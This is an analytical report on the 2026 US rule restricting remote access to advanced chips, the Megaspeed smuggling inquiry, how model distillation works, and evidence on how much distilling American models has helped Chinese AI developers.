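The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out, rather than treating computing power as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also covers data centres that serve companies with an ultimate parent in one of those places. BIS will review applications case by case. Because this is an interim final rule, companies must already obey it while the public comments on it.

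"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of chips needed to reach the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

A data centre could therefore rent 757 H100s to Chinese customers without needing a licence under this part of the rule. For Nvidia's B300, which is at least two and a half times as powerful, the limit is at most about 300 chips, or about four standard racks.

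A few hundred chips are far too few to train a frontier model. Cunningham estimates that a model on the scale of Kimi K3 takes about five days to train on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. At that rate, training it on 300 would take more than two years. A few hundred chips are still useful for small experiments and for serving users.

A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places. The rule therefore adds up the compute in linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Adding up their compute should work well against large training runs, which need fast connections between sites. It is less effective against inference, because unconnected data centres can each answer their own users'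 requests. The rule is likely to hold back the training of new Chinese models more than the use of existing ones.

A data centre operator that bought chips for local customers also needs a licence before it starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers, even if it was not the chips' original buyer. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that want to expand, but weaker for those that already have all the chips they need.

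A separate part of the rule deals with smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those five countries. But it covers only the licence for the destination, so an American company that rents large numbers of chips in Malaysia to Chinese developers is still subject to the other part of the rule.

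BIS also closed some of the ways in which chip factories could clear orders from designers in countries subject to licence requirements. The change addresses the weakness that Huawei exploited when it ordered dies from TSMC through other design companies. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

### Disputed points in the rule

The exemption for recommender systems could become a large gap in the controls. Data centres don't need a licence to provide computing power for commercial systems that choose which products or videos to show people. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Yet the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and ByteDance and Alibaba do both. Enforcers can tell the two uses apart only if they know what is running on the chips, which the data centre's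 operator may not know and the customer may not want to reveal.

The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it also appears to exclude chips that stay in the United States. If so, a Chinese company would not need a licence under the rule to rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia. The US government can question American cloud companies more easily than foreign ones, but much of this renting would stay hidden unless the companies had to identify their customers, a requirement ChinaTalk considers essential.

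Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments "contestable". If the bureau's view prevails, some data centre operators could face penalties for rentals they thought were legal. They would probably cite the bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defence. The firm also suggests that companies consider commenting on the rule's threshold and its method of adding up linked sites before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

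### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI draws on. Nvidia found equipment containing about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000 are the chips listed in the table of alleged cases. Epoch AI's estimate allows for anywhere from none to all of these having reached China, since a chip missing from an inventory may be in a warehouse or in transit. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

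The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to the Commerce and Justice Departments' statement. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation.

The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry into Megaspeed after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Commerce Department answered that it had acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce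 Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). No charges had been made public by 1 December 2026.

According to both accounts, the Justice Department took over, but the public evidence doesn't establish why the Commerce Department stepped back. The evidence is clearer on the delay in putting Megaspeed on the trade blacklist. In mid-November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department had not. President Trump described the disagreement as one between officials who wanted to be friendly with China and officials who wanted a fight, and called both views acceptable.

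The Treasury Department and the National Security Council then wrote the remote-access rule themselves, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they knew of no earlier BIS rule that had come from outside the bureau. A week later, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, 17 months after BIS agents had visited Megaspeed.

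Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Megaspeed's listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any took place. BIS can therefore cut off a supplier without proving a crime. Because the standard is low, a lack of evidence is a less convincing explanation for the long delay, since the reported gap between imports and inventory would have been grounds for concern much earlier.

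Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the new rule would affect China much more than adding one company to the Entity List. That seems right, because another company can take over a blacklisted firm's customers, while the rule applies to every company that supplies them. But the rule also gives BIS many more companies to watch.

### What enforcement would take

Malaysia alone has 117 data centres, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). An inspector visiting one every working day would need more than five months to see them all. BIS would also need staff to process licence applications from five more countries, read the reports on exempt American companies and trace who owns each customer. The rule shifts much of this work to chip exporters, factories and data centres, which must look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. They have a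 commercial reason not to search thoroughly, so the government still has to check some of their answers.

Inspections can also miss diverted chips. Inspectors see where the chips are on one day, and a seller can move them the next. In one of the smaller cases on Epoch AI's list, a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to check that the equipment had been properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

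Chip-location checks could tell inspectors where to look. In the simplest design, each chip contains a secret key. A trusted server nearby sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2.

A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. Southern Malaysia is about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China, and a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so a quick reply to a server in southern Malaysia would prove that the chip is not in China. A slow reply could simply reflect a congested network, but inspectors could concentrate on chips that answer slowly or not at all.

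The method depends on the key staying secret, because otherwise another machine could answer in place of a missing chip. It also needs trusted servers near the data centres and cooperation from chipmakers. Chips already in use may lack suitable keys, so the checks would help less in finding the hundreds of thousands already smuggled.

Location checks would not help with rented chips, because those chips are where their owners say they are. To enforce the limit on remote access, BIS has to know who the customers are and how much computing power each uses. A data centre's billing records contain some of this information, but a Chinese developer could stay out of them by renting through an intermediary. US export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so an operator can't escape liability by failing to ask, but proving that it should have asked takes longer than counting chips.

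### First effects in Southeast Asia

The governments most affected have not openly resisted the rule. Singapore said on 16 November that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. It was also studying the details and talking to US officials. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia told its data centres to comply. After the Megaspeed listing, the Malaysian government instructed the investment authority to tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies.

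Malaysia has a lot to lose from a conflict with either the United States or China. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. The United States was its largest foreign investor overall, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

Early evidence of the rule's economic effect is anecdotal. A property consultant in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data centre boom, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously, said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Even if that is right, much of that capacity may never have been certain. The same person said that operators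 sign large electricity contracts early to secure the price, and reserve half of the capacity for Chinese clients who have yet to arrive.

Data centres that already serve online shops and social media may avoid the worst effects because recommender systems are exempt. For the others, the effect depends largely on how many licences BIS grants before the 17 February deadline. China has some leverage over that decision, because its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls ends on 10 January, more than five weeks earlier.

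## How distillation copies capability from one model to another

A Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent enough American chips can still learn from American models through distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. The technique is common. Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026) reports that Google and Apple use it to build some of their models, and that US security agencies call it legitimate and useful while accusing Chinese companies of abusing it. Experiments suggest that distillation passes on skills such as step-by-step reasoning far better than knowledge. The student also needs a good base model to start from, and building one takes most of the compute.

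### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) instead trained one model, the student, to match all the probabilities produced by another, the teacher. They worked with images and speech, but the method is the same for text.

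Take the sentence "I really like chocolate" again, and suppose that only three words could follow the first three.

| Next word | Teacher (p) | Student A (q) | Student B (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| cake | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| gravel | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The ordinary loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 for both students, although student B rates gravel as more likely than cake. Distillation compares the whole columns:

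distillation loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

This gives 0.75 for student A, the lowest value possible with this teacher, and 1.07 for student B. Training that reduces this loss therefore corrects student B's mistake about "gravel", even though the sentence contains neither "cake" nor "gravel".

A strong teacher is often almost certain of the right answer, and then the probabilities of the wrong ones are too small to affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues got around this by dividing every score z by a number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

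pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The student trains at the same temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards. If the developer also knows the right answers, the full loss combines the two:

loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × T² × distillation loss

Here λ sets how much weight the teacher gets, and T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

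Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network (the student) also learned to match the probabilities of the large one (the teacher), it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because its bias, a number that sets how readily it answers "3", was too low. After they adjusted the bias, it got only 14 wrong. They chose the adjustment that worked best on the test itself, so 14 is an optimistic result, but the student had still learned a lot about the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

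### What remains when the teacher returns only text

Companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only its text, not its probabilities. The student's developer can still train it on the teacher's text with the ordinary loss, as if a person had written that text. With enough text the result is much the same, because a teacher that gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.70 will write it in about 70 answers out of 100. But one answer carries much less information than the full list of probabilities, so the student needs more examples.

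The simplest training text is a set of questions with the teacher's answers. For hard problems, the teacher's reasoning is more useful, because the answer to a mathematics question may be a single number while the reasoning gives the student thousands of tokens to learn from. Developers of closed models have therefore tended to hide the full reasoning. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini showed users only a summary.

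A developer can also collect records of agents at work, including their commands, the results and what they did next. Some of the newest published work does this. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then training a smaller model on those plans to do the coordinating. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives no test results for the smaller model. GPT-4o was also nearly two years old by then, so the project provides little evidence of what a student model can learn from the best agents of 2026.

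Finally, the teacher can score the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning (RL). A score holds far less information than a full solution, but it applies to mistakes the student makes. Teachers can also grade training data. In 2025, Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

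### From questions to a finished student

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is a good example because the company distilled its own model and had no reason to hide the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used R1 to train six smaller models.

The DeepSeek team began with questions, mostly ones with checkable answers. About half of the final examples are mathematics and a quarter are programming. For each reasoning question, an intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions, and the team kept only the correct ones. A fixed rule could check some solutions, such as those with a numerical answer. For others, another DeepSeek model compared the solution with a reference answer. The team also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

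This filtering can make the training data more accurate than the teacher normally is. If the teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, four attempts will include at least one correct solution 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and the student trains only on a correct one.

About 600,000 reasoning examples were left, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks. It then trained existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the whole set. DeepSeek skipped the usual last step, further reinforcement learning, to show what distillation could do alone, but said that adding it could improve the student models substantially.

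The Shanghai Jiao Tong project used distillation on a much smaller scale, with a closed model as the teacher. According to AsiaOne, the researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

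### Style, knowledge and reasoning

In the Shanghai project, graders rated the student model's answers more highly after it was trained on 10,750 examples, but its scores on factual questions did not improve (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *O1 Replication Journey*).

Researchers at Berkeley had seen the same pattern a year earlier. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the student 81%. But the 13-billion-parameter student did worse on a test of factual questions than it had before this training.

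| Model | Score on factual questions |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20 |
| After training on varied ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| After training on 6,000 examples resembling the test | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

The student models had picked up ChatGPT's style and sounded confident whether or not they were right. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that a small amount of later training mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Imitation on a narrow task worked much better, though part of the gain to a score of 27 may come from practice at giving the short answers the test required. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

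That study predates reasoning models, and its conclusion that imitation is a "false promise" has not held up for mathematics and programming. In its R1 experiments, DeepSeek directly compared distillation with RL by training two copies of a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, one by distillation and the other by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. In the table, AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

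| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| RL alone, 32 billion parameters | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation beat RL on all three tests. It closed 78% of the gap between the RL model and the teacher in mathematics, 66% in programming and only 43% in science. The contrast is even clearer in the smallest student, which scored three times as high as GPT-4o in the mathematics competition but far lower on the science questions, where knowing facts matters more. So the old finding about knowledge still seems to hold, while skill at working through a problem transfers well.

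The exact scores warrant some caution because AIME has only 30 questions, and *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured the same 32-billion-parameter student at 60.0%, or 18 correct answers.

DeepSeek's 72.6 is an average over repeated attempts, so part of the difference may come from one unlucky run. The Qwen base model's pretraining data may also have included reasoning written by other models, which would make any later training look more effective. To rule this out for RL, DeepSeek repeated the RL experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model released before o1. That model scored 22.3 on AIME, compared with 7.9 for the ordinary version.

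Distillation can produce good results with far fewer than 800,000 examples. *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning Eliciting Efficient Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one public set of 114,000 reasoning examples and a second set of 1,000 that was distilled from R1. Training on an earlier version of the smaller set, combined with a technique that makes the model check its work for longer, allowed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the base model probably already had most of what it needed and learned from the examples to work at length and correct itself.

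### The compute a student still needs

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the cost of distillation into three parts. With the usual approximations for large models, the number of operations is

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The terms stand for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. A developer that distils someone else's model pays for the middle term through the price of the service and escapes the last one, which is usually by far the largest.

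The first term can be small. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre may rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips could finish the training in under an hour. Training a student ten times as large on ten times as many examples would take about three days. Limits on chips therefore do little to stop this step.

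Pretraining the base model takes far more compute. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 4,000 times as many as the single pass. The same 757 chips would need four months, not counting the experiments beforehand. RL also takes a lot of compute. R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by RL alone, made 5.3 million attempts at problems, many of them thousands of tokens long. Distillation lets a follower skip much of this trial and error, but it doesn't supply the base model. This fits Ivanov's finding that about half of recent progress in open-weight models came from something other than lower pretraining loss.

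A developer could also use distillation for pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is always better.

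They also found that a better teacher can produce a worse student. In simplified form, their law is

L_S = L_T + g × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

where L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants. The second term is the student's failure to match its teacher, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. But the factor g grows as the teacher pulls ahead of what the student can learn. Improving the teacher lowers L_T and raises g, and past some point the rise in g outweighs the gain. A weak developer may therefore get less out of the best American model than a strong one does.

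These experiments used the teacher's full probabilities, which customers of a closed model don't get, and measured only how well the student predicts ordinary text. They are a poor guide to how much reasoning a student can learn from written solutions.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

The title of the Shanghai paper says that its student surpassed o1-preview. In a separate run, on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the student solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, one more than o1-preview. But *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher in this run was a different model, o1-mini, which solved 21. Huang and colleagues describe the teacher as a ceiling on the student's performance, and warn that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

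A student can outperform its teacher, as some did in the Apple experiments. This is easiest to understand when the student is the larger model and the teacher only helps it get started. Training only on the teacher's correct solutions can also raise the limit on what the student achieves. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on average in a single attempt, but given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 90% at least once. A student that learned to produce those rare correct solutions every time would beat R1's single-attempt score by about ten points. The best of DeepSeek's students scored 72.6%.

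Further RL is the most plausible way for a student to surpass its teacher, because it rewards correct answers rather than answers that resemble the teacher's. A student that has learned good habits from distillation also solves more problems early in RL, so it has more successes to learn from. But its developer then needs compute for millions of attempts, just as the teacher's developer did. Guo and colleagues also expect that going beyond the current limits will require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

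A student model can surpass its teacher more easily than it can surpass the newest model from the teacher's developer, which may have built a better one by the time the student is ready. A company can only distil a model it can query, so each month an American laboratory keeps a model in-house delays the student by a month, however well distillation works.

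## How much distillation has helped Chinese developers

By Anthropic's count, Chinese developers have queried Claude well over 150 million times through accounts that broke Anthropic's rules. These queries have probably helped them a good deal with reasoning and agents. But they are unlikely to explain most of the narrowing of the gap with US developers since 2023, because much of that narrowing came before the campaigns that US agencies describe.

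### What investigators saw and what they inferred

The strongest evidence is what Chinese developers have published themselves, since researchers have little reason to invent a dependence on American models. In a review carried by AsiaOne, Reuters examined papers, patents, company disclosures and job notices, and found companies writing software to automate distillation and specialist workers preparing the material. This shows that the practice is widespread, but the papers Reuters describes mostly concern small models and don't show how much output from American models went into China's best ones. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, also reviewed Chinese papers and concluded that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models, but inferred this from papers that describe the method, not its effect.

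Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses the company's own logs to attribute more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic could see the requests and payment details but had to infer who was behind them. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and found that MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's product plans. It also had to infer the purpose, but training is a fairly safe inference because DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a scoring guide, both of which are useful for training and rarely needed otherwise.

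Anthropic's later counts are much larger. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba in about six weeks of spring 2026, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from SCSP, a Washington think tank. In September, Anthropic raised the figure to 151 million for May to July, according to a Reuters story, Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Anthropic also linked 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

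| Developer | February 2026 count | Later counts | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | none given | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none given | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | none given | 28.8 million, then 151 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

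The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked any of these figures, and Anthropic competes with the accused companies. It also campaigns for tighter export controls. Anthropic alleges that in some exchanges, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers through Claude and kept the answers as training data. Some of those conversations allegedly contained sensitive information.

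Google and OpenAI have disclosed less. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes an effort since early July to make the company's models reproduce their hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that the company gave no hard evidence.

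On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American AI models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies list which models each company queried and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. The agencies' two broadest claims are inferences. They say Beijing probably knew, which CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes as tacit encouragement without direction. They also say distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, which a count of queries can't establish.

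The dates in the advisory are also a problem. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and list GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of Claude among its targets. But the original R1, the release that made DeepSeek famous, came out in January 2025, before all of these. Of the models listed, only some variants of GPT-4 existed by then. The agencies may mean later updates of V3 and R1, but then the finding has little bearing on the original R1.

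The White House memo of April 2026 contains the least evidence. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, but conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. SCSP's headline total of 44.8 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so it isn't separate confirmation.

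### The exchanges compared with a training run

Anthropic's counts of exchanges can be roughly compared with the amount of data used in training, assuming that each exchange yields 5,355 tokens. That is the average for the examples DeepSeek made with R1 to train its smaller models. DeepSeek used 800,000 of those examples, and it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Alleged campaign | Tokens | Compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | Share of V3's pretraining text |
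|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges | 0.8 billion | 0.2 times | 0.005% |
| MiniMax, 13 million | 70 billion | 16 times | 0.5% |
| Moonshot, 23 million | 123 billion | 29 times | 0.8% |
| Alibaba, 151 million | 809 billion | 189 times | 5.5% |

The assumed length is probably generous. "Billions of tokens" over "millions of exchanges", the agencies' wording, would fit something nearer 1,000 tokens each.

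Even on the generous assumption, none of these companies could have built a base model from Claude's answers. But DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to greatly improve the reasoning of its small models, and MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba apparently collected many times that number. These volumes are consistent with a large benefit in the later stages of training, but they rule out Chinese models being simply copies. They may understate the benefit, since Anthropic says that some requests were for new reinforcement learning (RL) tasks, and a model in training can attempt one good task thousands of times.

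DeepSeek is the exception, because the Claude exchanges traced to it are too few to have mattered much, unless most of its queries went undetected or went to other companies. Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the agencies call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes distilled data. But the traced exchanges would have cost only about $12,000 at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens. The main expense missing from the $5.6 million is the cost of developing the teacher model.

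### The main reason, or one factor among several

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in having its account believed.

The timing counts against the official. SCSP read the following gaps off a chart of Epoch AI's capability index, so they are approximate:

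| Date | Gap between the best US and Chinese models |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 points |
| January 2025 (release of R1) | 3 points |
| November 2025 | 9 points |
| July 2026 (release of Kimi K3) | 5 points |

According to the agencies, the campaigns began in late 2024. By January 2025 the gap had already shrunk by almost 90%, and it then tripled during the first year of the campaigns. Undetected distillation may have begun earlier, but the 2023 Berkeley experiments suggest that it would have passed on mostly style.

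The official's view fits the last row better. The gap narrowed again in 2026, when Anthropic counted by far the most exchanges. But Chinese developers were also getting more compute through smuggling and rentals abroad. Even SCSP, which wants action against distillation, warns that converging scores can't be used to tell distillation from genuine engineering gains.

Chinese laboratories' published methods give some support to the view that distillation has mattered less. DeepSeek's RL experiments produced strong reasoning without a teacher's solutions. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and outsiders can test that claim. But a company that broke another's terms has good reason to leave this out of a technical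 report, so a report that doesn't mention American data is weak evidence that none was used.

On this evidence, calling distillation the main reason for Chinese developers' progress is too strong for the period since 2023, but it could be true for 2026. Calling it "one factor" is easier to defend, mostly because the phrase is vague enough to be true whether distillation explained a tenth of recent progress or half.

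China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right about the technique, and the US agencies agree, but this doesn't answer their charge, which concerns fake accounts and forbidden uses. The ministry also says that many US companies distil Chinese models, but the article names none, and the owners of open-weight models often permit this. CyberScoop makes a better case for a double standard by pointing out that American developers are defending lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally. The lawsuits bear on whether the US complaint is fair, but not on how much distillation helped Chinese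 developers.

### What would separate the explanations

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models much harder to distil, which provides a partial test of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. If Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, the next Chinese models should fall further behind, even those from companies with enough chips, and they should fall furthest behind in reasoning and agent work. If engineering mattered more, how far they lag should depend mostly on access to compute.

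Early reports suggest that distillation matters. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the model told Reuters that better safeguards were partly to blame. The US rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, too late to have caused much of that delay. Another source said safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil Google's and Meta's latest models instead. That switch suggests Moonshot still needed distillation. But these accounts are anonymous, and a delay of a few months at one company doesn't show how good its model would have been without distillation.

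The chip rule makes the test harder to interpret from now on, because Chinese developers are losing some of their compute and some of the models they distil from at nearly the same time. Comparing companies may help. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips, while Moonshot rents its training compute abroad. If both fall behind by similar amounts, the likelier cause is the loss of distillation, but if Moonshot falls much further behind, the likelier cause is the loss of compute.

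A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same base model, only one of them on the outputs of American models, and compare them on private tests. Only the Chinese laboratories could do this with their best models, and they would gain nothing by publishing the results. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how much any one laboratory depends on distillation. It says a bill before Congress could force the US government to find out.

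### Whether it is illegal

Distillation is not in itself illegal. The American companies mainly allege breach of contract, because their terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs without permission, as the policy researcher Helen Toner explained to the Senate (Toner (2026)). These terms are hard to enforce, since the companies would have to prove who was behind accounts that resellers opened under false names, then collect damages from a firm in China.

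Copyright probably offers an even weaker claim, because US law protects works by human authors and a model's answer usually has none. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting on such theft but promised nothing specific. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, asks Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks are illegal", which suggests that existing law leaves doubt.

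### Countermeasures and their costs

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers buy access from resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations". Banning an account achieves little when the reseller can open another. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

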